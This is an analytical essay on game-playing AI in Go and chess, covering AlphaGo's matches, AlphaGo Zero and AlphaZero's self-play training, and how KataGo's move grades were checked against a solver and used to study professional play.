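Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in game 4. Lee had lost the first three games and was losing this one too when he wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre of the board. Gu Li called it a "divine move". Redmond, in American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), called it "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win.

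AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, while still estimating its chance of winning at about 70%. WFDD's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores Win Against Computer* explained that this estimate was too high because the program had not properly taken Lee's move into account. The estimate fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of very poor moves and resigned at move 180. David Ormerod of the website Go Game Guru suspected a known weakness of tree search, which can discard an unlikely-looking line early and so miss the one continuation that matters. If he was right, AlphaGo's search failed to examine an improbable move by Lee in game 4, although the same method had led it to play an improbable move of its own in game 2.

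Move 78 does not work, because Black can refute it by threatening the new stone from below. Some commentators found this reply at the time, and a strong amateur could find it with some thought. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review that used KataGo, found that AlphaGo would have stayed comfortably ahead after this reply. Judged by results alone, however, move 78 looks like the better of the two moves, because the game turned around almost immediately after it.

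Leela Zero, another open-source program, refuted the move less clearly. When a Go player tested the position with it in 2018, it made the same mistake as AlphaGo at move 79. Black still won when Leela Zero played both sides from move 83 onwards, but one game adds little evidence that the wedge fails. The reply from below is much better evidence, because players can check the variations themselves.

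Lee may still have been right to play the wedge. If every move loses against correct replies, the best choice is the one most likely to provoke a mistake. Suppose an ordinary move would have given AlphaGo a 10% chance of going wrong and the wedge gave it a 40% chance. The wedge would then be four times as likely to work against AlphaGo, though no better against a perfect opponent. "The best move" can therefore mean the best against a particular opponent or the best against perfect play, and a win against one opponent is evidence only for the first.

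### Was move 37 decisive?

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) wrote that move 37 "proved to be decisive" because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. AlphaGo's win is weak evidence for this. Suppose an observer thinks AlphaGo's chance of winning after move 37 was equally likely to be 80% or 70%. After AlphaGo wins, the probability that the 80% figure was right rises only from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. Players can also win after unsound moves, as Lee did in another game after his move 78.

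The stone proved useful later, but this is also weak evidence that move 37 was good. Both players choose their later moves to suit the stones already on the board, so a stone near the centre will often end up mattering. The 10 points Kierulf counted are more than the 7.5 that White received in compensation, but they don't show how much the move gained. To work that out, one would have to subtract what Black could have gained by playing elsewhere on move 37, which this one game can't show.

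Go engines can estimate how good move 37 was. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit, but only after one other black move and White's answer to it. This strongly supports the move and counts against the experts who thought it was an error. KataGo's developer adds that the engine's evaluation of the position barely changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves, and that Lee's reply was fine.

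An engine's evaluation before a move is already based on the player choosing well, so it cannot rise much when the player does. Even a brilliant move that saved the game would leave the evaluation roughly level if the engine had already found the move. The flat evaluation therefore shows that move 37 was not a mistake, but it doesn't show that the move was unimportant. The developer's other finding, that both players had different ways to play that were about equally good, does count against Hassabis. If AlphaGo could have played elsewhere and kept the same chances, move 37 did not decide the game. Another contributor to the same discussion, who had also consulted modern engines, judged it a very good move but not the best one. Different versions of an engine can easily rank such close moves differently.

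KataGo is a better judge of move 37 than AlphaGo, because AlphaGo's approval of its own move is not an independent check. DeepMind's official commentary, announced that September in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (Garlock, 2016), combined the opinions of Fan, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang with AlphaGo's estimates. KataGo works similarly to AlphaGo, so the two could make the same mistakes. But its developer says that engines are furthest ahead of people in long-term judgement in quiet positions, which move 37 required. They are weakest in sharp tactical fights, where professionals still occasionally calculate better.

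The move may have helped AlphaGo in a way that no engine would detect. Lee used a sixth of his remaining time on the reply, and by the last quarter of the game he had only a minute for each move. Regan thought Lee then stumbled for lack of time. He also wrote that the move "did not win the game" in analytical terms but was a blow in human terms. This is plausible, and Deep Blue's stray rook move may have unsettled Kasparov in the same way. But any sufficiently strange move could take an opponent 15 minutes to answer, so this effect would be a poor reason to admire move 37. Measuring it would have required replaying the game against a Lee who had never seen the move.

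In an article on AlphaGo's innovations, Google DeepMind (2017) wrote that the program's greatest strength was not any one move. This more modest description fits the engine analysis better than "decisive" does. Move 37 was a sound move that experts had wrongly ruled out, but AlphaGo could probably have won the game without it.

### How much a 4–1 score proves

The match is better evidence about the player than about the move, because it contains five results instead of one. It is still a small sample. If two players are equal and there are no draws, five games can go 2^5 = 32 ways, all equally likely. A named player wins exactly four games in five of these ways and all five in one, so the chance of at least four wins is

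(5 + 1) / 32 = 18.75%

AlphaGo could therefore have done this well about once in every five or six matches against an equal opponent.

A score of 4–1 is an average of 0.8 per game. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating lead that would produce it:

d = 400 × log10(0.8 / 0.2) = 241

The margin around this figure runs from 160 rating points below Lee to 920 points above him. A player at the lower limit has a 28% chance of winning each game, and only a 2.5% chance of scoring four or more out of five. A player at the upper limit has a 99.5% chance of winning each game, and only a 2.5% chance of scoring four or fewer.

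The result was much stronger evidence against what Lee himself had predicted. He had expected to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1. If he really had an 80% chance in each game, AlphaGo's chance of winning at least four was

5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5 = 0.67%

The match made it very unlikely that Lee was clearly the better player, but it could not show that AlphaGo was better.

The last game made a large difference to the estimate. If Lee had won it, the score would have been 3–2, which implies a lead of only 70 points. Fan, who wrote DeepMind's commentary on the game, thought a second win might have meant that Lee had found the key to beating AlphaGo. The score would then no longer have reflected the balance between them, because the usual calculation assumes that the chances stay the same from game to game, and Lee's would have improved as he learned to play against a program that did not change during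 the match.

Game 5 was also closer than the final score of the match suggests. Hassabis said AlphaGo made a "bad mistake" early on. Fan (2016), in *Challenge Match*, places the turning point at move 79, when Lee retreated to safety instead of extending into the centre. Fan believed Lee would have extended in perhaps nine games out of ten from that position. AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances reached 76% on the next move and 92% by move 144. Fan wrote that "we will never know" whether extending would have changed the result.

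AlphaGo's October version had won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It had also beaten Fan 5–0 in their formal games, but won their faster informal games only 3–2, according to the University of Alberta. DeepMind reported that the Seoul version won more than half of its games against the October one after giving it three or four free moves, though it warned that the rating it calculated for the new version came from self-play. These results make it likely that AlphaGo was already stronger than Lee in March 2016, which the five games in Seoul would not have been enough to show on their own.

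### AlphaGo Master

Around the turn of the year DeepMind tested a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, in fast online games against leading professionals. It won all 60. In May 2017 it played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in a formal match with much more thinking time, and won 3–0. The same calculation as before gives these figures for each set of games:

| Opponent | Score | Chance of doing this well between equals | Plausible rating lead |
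|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, 2015 (formal games) | 5–0 | 3.1% | Above −15 |
| Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 18.75% | −160 to +920 |
| Online professionals, 2016–17 | 60–0 | About 1 in 10^18 | Above +480 |
| Ke Jie, 2017 | 3–0 | 12.5% | Above −150 |

The match against the strongest opponent is almost the weakest evidence in the table because it was so short. Three wins in a row are not unusual between equal players. The results of the 60 online games can't be explained by luck, though the 480-point lead is calculated as if all the professionals were one opponent of average strength.

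The online games have a different weakness, which is their short time limits. These hurt people more than a program that can examine tens of thousands of positions a second, so a lead in fast games may overstate the lead in slow ones. The match with Ke, which was played at a slower speed, partly addresses this. If professionals had been AlphaGo's equals at slower speeds, a 3–0 win would have been possible but not very likely. Together, that win and the online results are convincing evidence that Master was better than any human player.

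Hassabis tweeted that Ke had "pushed AlphaGo right to the limit" (Fortune, 2017). That was a judgement about the quality of the play, and it is compatible with a 3–0 score. But AlphaGo gave up points whenever that made a win safer, so a narrow win is not evidence that it was close to losing.

A perfect score like 60–0 can't show how large the gap is, so testers sometimes give the weaker side a head start until it begins to win some games. An interviewee in Lantz's *Go Lives* describes casual online games in which the engine FineArt gives professionals two stones, worth about 18 or 19 points, and still wins around 90% of the time. These games are also fast, with about a minute per move, but they measure how far ahead the engine is.

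None of this tests move 37 directly, because no professional replayed that position against Master. But professionals did come to trust the experts' old rules less. Zhou Ruiyang said in 2017 that no move was unplayable any more and that everyone was trying new styles. Some of the new openings spread to amateurs. One of them admits in the discussion of move 37 that amateurs avoid the old variations because they have heard they are bad, without being able to see why. KataGo's developer doubts that copying openings helps people much. A small advantage in the opening matters between top engines, but human players make so many larger mistakes afterwards that it seldom decides their games.

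## 2017 to 2018: learning from results alone

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was first trained to imitate human games. In October 2017 DeepMind published a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and learned by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They also trained a second network of the same design on human games, which let them check whether the program that agrees more with experts is the better player.

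### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network for the jobs of AlphaGo's policy and value networks, and again estimates results on a scale from −1 to +1. At the start the network's weights are random, and so is the program's play. Training then repeats these steps:

1. In each position, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It works much like AlphaGo's search, but uses only the network to evaluate new positions, without rollouts.
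2. The program chooses a move according to how many simulations began with it. For the first 30 moves it picks at random in proportion to these counts, so that the games differ. After that it plays the move with the highest count.
3. When the game ends, the rules decide the winner. The program stores each position with the search's counts and the result.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's counts, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the real result.
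5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of simulations that the search gave it.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, move B 10% and a third move 30%, and estimates the result at 0.2. The search finds that B leads to better positions, so it uses 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on B, 400 on A and 200 on the third move, or 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The second part of the loss is then 1.72. It would fall to 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched these shares, so training makes B much more likely in similar positions. If the player goes on to win, the first part of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training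 raises the estimate. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the estimate.

The search's counts are the program's own judgement, so only the winner is strictly an outcome. If the program trained on the counts alone, the search and the network could reinforce each other's mistakes. The results of finished games correct the network's estimates of who is winning, which the next search uses to compare moves.

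Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would do this by luck about once in 50 attempts. To save time, the program resigned games that looked hopeless, so it risked giving up too early, as Kasparov did when he resigned a drawn position. To measure how often this happened, the researchers switched resignation off in 10% of games. They set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won.

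### The matches against earlier versions

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it played AlphaGo Lee in a 100-game match under the time limits used in Seoul and won 100–0. By the same calculation as for AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins, this implies a lead of at least 570 rating points.

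The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 points. A separate tournament with five seconds per move gave these ratings:

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
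| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

The 327-point gap between Zero and Master predicts that Zero would score about 87 out of 100, close to the 89 it scored in the slower match. Search adds 2,130 points to the bare network, so the search's choices are much better than the network's first guesses and therefore worth imitating in step 4.

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement, attributed the program's strength to its freedom from "the limits of human knowledge". The matches alone are weak support for this, because Zero's opponents differed from it in more than their use of human games. AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design, and Silver and colleagues found that the newer type of network added more than 600 rating points and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Master shared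 Zero's design and training method, but it started from human games and also used rollouts and hand-designed descriptions of the board. It still became stronger than any human, so imitation doesn't permanently limit a program that goes on to learn from results.

### Two networks of the same design

For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network with Zero's design to predict the moves in amateur games from an internet server. They then tested it and the self-play networks on a separate collection of professional games. They counted only each network's first choice in each position when measuring agreement with experts. The error in predicting winners is the average squared difference between a network's estimated chance of winning and the result, so a network that always estimated 50% would have an error of 0.25.

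| Network | Agreement with professionals | Error in predicting winners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network trained by self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network, combined with the same kind of search, played better at first. The self-play program beat it within 24 hours of starting to train and was ahead of AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours.

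This is the most direct evidence that a program can agree with experts more often and still play worse. The two three-day networks had the same design and took the same test. The human-trained one agreed with professionals more often, by 5.3 percentage points, so choosing by agreement would have picked the weaker player. Such a reversal was already possible in theory because of the ceiling on agreement.

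The self-play network also predicted winners better, improving on the 50% guess by 0.073, compared with 0.043 for the human-trained network. One sentence in the researchers' own version of the paper reverses this result, but their table contradicts that sentence and the published text corrects it.

Some of this advantage came from the training settings. When training on human games, the researchers gave who won only a hundredth of the usual weight, to stop the network from memorising results. Predicting the winners of human games is also an imperfect measure of strength. The 40-day network was much stronger than the three-day one, yet its prediction error was slightly larger. A program may correctly judge a position as won and still be marked wrong because the professional later made a mistake and lost.

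The experiment doesn't prove that human games are useless. A network trained on professional games might have played better than one trained on amateur games, and self-play supplied millions of new games while the human collection stayed the same size. These differences help explain why one program was stronger, but ranking the two programs by their agreement with human moves still put the weaker one first.

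A second experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of amateur games because all its networks learned from the same self-play games. Merging the separate policy and value networks slightly reduced agreement with professionals but added about 600 rating points, partly because computation was faster.

Agreement with professionals was still a rough guide to playing strength early on. A network that chooses at random among 250 moves matches a professional about 0.4% of the time, so the self-play network's agreement must have risen greatly as it learned. The network trained for 40 days also agreed with professionals more often than the one trained for three days. Agreement became misleading for comparing two strong programs that had learned in different ways.

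The blogger Gavin inferred that even the best humans choose a suboptimal move at least half the time, since AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and disagrees with professionals on about half their moves. This doesn't follow, because many positions have several equally good moves. Even the network trained to copy people disagreed with professionals 45.7% of the time. The agreement figures also describe AlphaGo Zero's network without search. Its rating of 3,055 was well below AlphaGo Lee's, so many of the disagreements may be the network's mistakes. Gavin later conceded that the argument also wrongly treats the moves of a game as independent of each other.

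### Which human openings survived

Go players have developed many standard corner sequences, called joseki. During its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero discovered five that professionals commonly play, including the "small avalanche" and the "knight's move pincer".

The corner sequences AlphaGo Zero played changed during training. After 10 hours of training, its most common sequence began with a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played a 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often played the same sequence, but AlphaGo Zero later switched to a variation they had not known.

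The program also learned some things in an unusual order. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones by repeatedly threatening to capture it, sometimes across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero didn't learn them until much later in training.

Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association discussed these findings alongside Singh in *A big step for AI*, a *Nature* forum. They noted that the program's openings and endgames had converged on human ones, and took this as a sign that centuries of human play had not been entirely wrong. They still found some of its middle-game decisions mysterious.

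AlphaGo Zero learned from results and had no human games to copy, so any expert opening it arrived at was independent evidence that the opening is good. A program trained on expert games may only be repeating what it was shown when it plays such an opening. Agreement with experts can therefore be evidence in their favour, provided that the system did not learn from them.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

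DeepMind next applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a more general program, AlphaZero. Chess games can end in a draw, so AlphaZero's network estimated the expected score instead of the chance of winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training.

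Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, collected reactions from grandmasters and from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad thought the result meant little, for several reasons:

- Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for critical positions, a skill its developers had worked hard on.
- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran 64 parallel search threads, far more than anyone had tested properly.
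- Its hash table, the memory where it stores positions it has already examined, was much too small for that many threads.
- AlphaZero ran on special chips that nobody could buy.

Romstad also called the four-hour figure "highly misleading", because DeepMind had used 5,000 of these chips to generate the training games. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero was playing on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like a laptop. He was exaggerating, since AlphaZero played the match on a single machine with four of the chips.

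The paper's other results were also less one-sided than its summary suggested. Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero had convincingly beaten Stockfish from each of 12 popular human openings. ChessBase pointed out that AlphaZero had lost three of the 50-game sets it played as Black. Not counting draws, it lost 2–1 in the Queen's Gambit, 2–0 in the Grünfeld Defence and 7–3 in a line of the Sicilian. AlphaZero won clearly as White from the same openings, so it came out ahead overall.

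A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a fuller test in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could divide the time freely among its moves. Stockfish used 44 processor cores, as it had in the computer championship. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it also had a 32-gigabyte hash table, up from one gigabyte in the first match, and databases of endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

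| Match | AlphaZero's average score | Draws | Rating lead | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 100 games | 0.640 | 72% | 100 | 0.022 |
| 2018, 1,000 games | 0.575 | 84% | 52 | 0.006 |

There were more draws under normal conditions, as Romstad had predicted. AlphaZero's lead was only about half as large as in the first match, but the evidence for it was stronger because its score was more than 12 standard errors above 0.5, compared with about six in 2017. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 decisive games, but it led by only 52 rating points because frequent draws keep ratings close together in top-level chess.

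AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, which addressed the complaint about Stockfish's age. AlphaZero won another match against a Stockfish variant with a strong opening book, a library of prepared first moves. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that this variant won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black.

The objection about hardware is harder to answer, because Stockfish could not use AlphaZero's chips. AlphaZero still won when the researchers gave it a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. With that limit, it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Raw computing power is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a match always tests a program together with the machine it runs on.

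AlphaZero's lead over programs like Stockfish did not last. Klein describes newer engines that combine Stockfish's style of search with a small neural network. They run on home computers and can beat Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero.

### Repeating the experiment with seven graphics cards

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) taught a program called QZero to play Go from scratch, using no human games and, unlike DeepMind, no search during training. Training took five months on seven graphics cards, much less equipment than DeepMind used.

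QZero's network estimates the value of every legal move. After a move, training adjusts that move's estimate towards the negative of the next position's estimated value for the opponent. If the position is worth 3 to the opponent, the move's estimate shifts towards −3. Later estimates therefore correct earlier ones, as in TD-Gammon.

Training the network on its own estimates failed at first. In three attempts, the random estimates corrected each other until the network gave every move the same value, and training never recovered. Liu and Wang then added an initial training phase in which the network learned directly from who won each finished game, and all three attempts with this phase succeeded.

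Liu and Wang gave QZero a reward of 5 for a win, plus a bonus that grew with the margin. Winning by half a point earned about 5.4, and winning by 20.5 points earned about 7.7. They wanted it to keep competing for territory late in the game, which AlphaGo often did not do. Designers have to decide how much a large win is worth, even though the rules determine the score.

QZero reached the rank of 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang equate to a rating of 2,000 to 2,100. When they call this comparable to AlphaGo, they mean AlphaGo's network without search, rated about 2,200. QZero's results confirm that a program can learn to play Go well from self-play on modest equipment, but it remained far below top professionals, who are rated about 3,600 to 3,800. It was still improving after five months, and Liu and Wang did not test how much stronger it would be with search added during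 play.

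## 2019 to 2026: from the result of a game to the quality of a move

AlphaGo Zero learned to judge who was winning from the results of whole games. But a player who loses wants to know which of about a hundred moves caused the loss, and the result alone doesn't show that. Many players now use KataGo, released in 2019, to find those moves. Researchers have also used KataGo and Leela Zero to grade millions of moves by professionals. These grades are estimates of what would have happened, so they need checking.

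### How an engine grades a move

The engine estimates the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the best alternative it can find, then takes the difference. Suppose Black extends along the left side on move 25, and the engine then estimates Black's chance of winning at 50%. The best alternative it finds is a move in the top right corner, after which Black's chance would be 52%. The extension is therefore 2 percentage points worse than the corner move.

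Measuring how much each move lowers a player's chance of winning shows how much it contributed to the result. Suppose the engine's estimates are consistent, so that the best move leaves the player's chance unchanged and any other move lowers it. Black starts at 50% and, after losing, ends at 0%. If White's moves lowered White's chance by a total of 30 percentage points, Black's moves must have lowered Black's chance by 80, because 50 + 30 − 80 = 0. In practice the engine revises its estimates as the game goes on, so the totals only roughly match the result.

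The percentages also depend on who is playing. Go has no element of chance, and the half point in White's compensation rules out draws, so with perfect play every position is either won or lost. A perfect player would judge that each move either preserves the result or turns a win into a loss. An estimate of 52% describes games between players about as strong as the engine, who still make mistakes. Between two beginners, a move that lowers the estimate by 2 percentage points would probably make no visible difference.

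A tester who distrusts the estimates can use rollouts, playing many games to the end after each move. If each move gets *n* games, the standard error of the difference between the two winning rates is

√(0.52 × 0.48/n + 0.50 × 0.50/n) ≈ 0.707/√n

With 100 games for each move, the standard error of the measured gap is about 7 percentage points, far more than the true gap of 2. With 5,000 games for each move, it falls to 1 point, so a measured gap of 2 would be two standard errors. But luck would push the measured gap below 2 about half the time. For an 80% chance that the measured gap is at least two standard errors, the tester needs about 10,000 games for each move, or 20,000 in all. At AlphaGo Zero's pace of 0.4 seconds per move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so one machine would need about 18 days to compare these two moves. Separating moves that differ by half a percentage point would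 take 16 times as long.

### Why the grades are circular

KataGo can grade a move in seconds because it doesn't play the game out. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) explains that KataGo searches without rollouts, as AlphaGo Zero did, and relies on its network's estimates of who will win. The network learned from the winner, the final score, and the owner of each point on the board at the end of earlier self-play games. A move's grade is therefore a forecast based on how other games ended.

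The engine also grades the player's moves against its own first choice, which by definition has no error. If a player finds a better move and the engine misjudges it, the engine counts it as a mistake. Grading by agreement with experts has the same limit, because it can't show that a player is better than the expert. The engine is a better judge than the experts it replaced, because engines of this kind have beaten them over many games. Its grades also distinguish harmless disagreements from disastrous ones, which a count of matching moves can't do. But winning games shows only that an engine's moves are good overall, and it can still be wrong about a particular position.

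Playing both lines out gives real results and can expose some errors. If the network wrongly counts a group of stones as safe, the opponent may capture it twenty moves later. But if the program never finds the capture, the finished games will repeat the error. A stronger engine, or the same engine with more time, may find it. However, most strong Go engines learned in similar ways, so they can share a weakness. Opponents trained to exploit KataGo have beaten it. An exact solver is a more independent check because it calculates the true result from the rules, as chess endgame databases do.

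### KataGo against a perfect player

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, made this check at the University of Alberta. No program can solve a full game of Go, but their solver can handle endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate regions. It works as follows:

1. It finds the stones that the opponent can never capture and the territory they enclose.
2. It treats each remaining region as a small game of its own and lists every possible sequence of moves there. These include several moves in a row by one player, because the other may be playing elsewhere.
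3. It calculates how much each move improves the player's position and chooses the largest improvement. If no move is clearly the largest, it searches ahead through the candidates.

The researchers started with 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. They also used modified versions with clearly separated regions, 126 positions from perfect games that began with nine of these, and 371 positions from simplified versions of the largest problem. They counted a move as correct if it kept the best possible result, and averaged five runs. The searches in this table used 100 simulations per move:

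| Positions | Weak network alone | Weak network with search | Strong network alone | Strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 simplified positions | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The problems in the last two groups were easier, partly because they often had four to ten winning moves, while most of the original problems had one or two.

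KataGo then played White against the solver from positions that White could win. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games that began from perfect-game positions (109 of 120, according to Husna) and won all 333 games that began from the simplified positions. It is unclear how much search KataGo used, because the thesis gives a limit of 100 simulations per move and the later paper gives 500.

KataGo started each of these games with a forced win and won 90.8% of them, so the figure doesn't mean that it would usually beat a perfect player from an even position. It must have made at least one mistake in each of the 11 games it lost. The success rate is lower than the 98.3% for single moves because one error can lose a whole game. A player with a 98.3% chance of being right on each move would make six correct moves in a row about 90% of the time (0.983^6).

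More search did not always help. The researchers doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 simulations to 102,400. With the strong network, the success rate rose, then began to fall. In one problem, White had a forced win but only one winning move, and KataGo's estimates for every move stayed below 40%. After 25,600 simulations, it was searching a losing move almost exclusively. In another problem, it found a winning move, then switched to a losing one as the search continued. More search time alone is therefore not a reliable check.

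KataGo also sometimes chose a winning move that did not gain the most. In 125 perfect-game positions with a clear largest gain, the strong network with search chose a move with that gain 85% of the time and a winning move 97.6% of the time. A tester who accepted only the largest gain as correct would have marked the other winning moves as mistakes.

These puzzles are unusual because half a point decides them and many regions have nearly equal values. Husna and Müller found that KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of this kind. An engine could misjudge such details and still be excellent in the opening, which no solver can check. But similar tests of other games also found errors. Two top programs for the board game awari, which people had assumed were almost perfect, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time when researchers checked their moves against a complete solution.

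### Seventy years of professional moves

The largest study to use these grades is *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). It used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* describes the analysis as simulating 10,000 ways the game could play out after each move. These are better understood as 10,000 steps of looking ahead, because KataGo's search doesn't play games to the end. Playing 20,000 full games for every move, at the pace above, would have taken one machine almost 300,000 years.

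The quality index for a move is

100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the human move)

with both chances in percentage points. The extension on move 25 would score 100 − (52 − 50) = 98.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. This index should fall over time because a growing database leaves fewer early sequences untried.

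Comparing the same players over time, Shin and colleagues found little change in quality from 1950 to 2016, followed by a sharp rise. Before 2016 the yearly index had moved only between about −0.2 and 0.2, according to ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions now humans are making a comeback*. Novelty also jumped after 2016, against its long decline. The researchers' regression, which adjusts for the player and the move number, gives these averages in percentage points, taking other moves before AlphaGo as zero:

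| Type of move | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved by 1.11 percentage points and other moves by 0.60. Professionals became much better at choosing when and how to depart from earlier games. New moves were still slightly worse than other moves after 2016, so the study doesn't show that novelty itself makes a move good.

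Players may simply have memorised engines' moves, so the researchers tested this in several ways. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer followed any earlier sequence. Moves played just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice improved too. The jump in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 engine moves, dated just before the change, to the database.

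These tests make it unlikely that memorising whole openings explains everything, but they are weaker evidence against memorising smaller patterns. A player can use a corner sequence learned from an engine on a board where the other three corners are new, and the index would count the whole sequence as new. Players may also have copied other engines' moves that differ from KataGo's first choice.

### Do better grades mean more wins?

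A greater worry is that professionals learned from engines like KataGo, which was used to grade their moves. Their scores could have risen because they played more like KataGo, including in positions where it is wrong. This is hard to check from game results for the profession as a whole, because every game between two professionals has one winner and one loser, so their average winning rate stays at 50% however much they all improve.

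Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, partly solved this problem by comparing groups of players. They used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. The first public engine of superhuman strength, an update of the program Leela, came out in February 2017. Before then, each of a professional's opening moves lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points on average. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 percentage points smaller, a drop of about 31%. Over a player's 15 moves, the total loss fell from about 37 percentage points to 26. The number of moves that lowered a player's chances by 10 percentage points or more fell by a third.

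All groups of professionals had some access to the new engines, so the researchers compared groups that probably used them to different degrees. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points more than older ones, and the two groups' trends had not differed before the release. An earlier version of the study, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), found that Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. Players had not improved after the release of a weaker program, Crazy Stone. These comparisons suggest that players improved by learning from strong engines, although the researchers had no records of who had used one.

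The younger players also won more games. Their winning rate against older players rose from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019, equivalent to an increase in their Elo lead from about 22 points to 60. These figures don't depend on an engine's evaluation of moves, so they are the best evidence that the higher grades reflected stronger play. But the older players were also ageing, which could have widened the gap anyway. After adjusting for the players' rankings and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimate the gain at 2.4 percentage points. They attribute only about 19% of it to better opening moves.

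### When experts learn from engines

Learning from engines changed Go openings. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted the first eight moves of corner sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The old favourites soon disappeared. The most popular new sequence, almost never played before 2017, rose to 18.7% of the total. The combined share of the four most common sequences had been 8–13% for years, then rose to 37%. Corner play thus became more uniform, while whole games diverged from previously recorded games at an earlier move. Both can be true because players can combine a few popular corner sequences in many new ways.

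Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, regrets the change. "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he said in an article quoted on a forum thread that smatovic started (2026). Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train with KataGo every day, but that even Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matches the AI's choice just over 37% of the time. That is slightly below the 40% for all professionals in the 1950–2021 study, though the two figures may cover different stages of the game.

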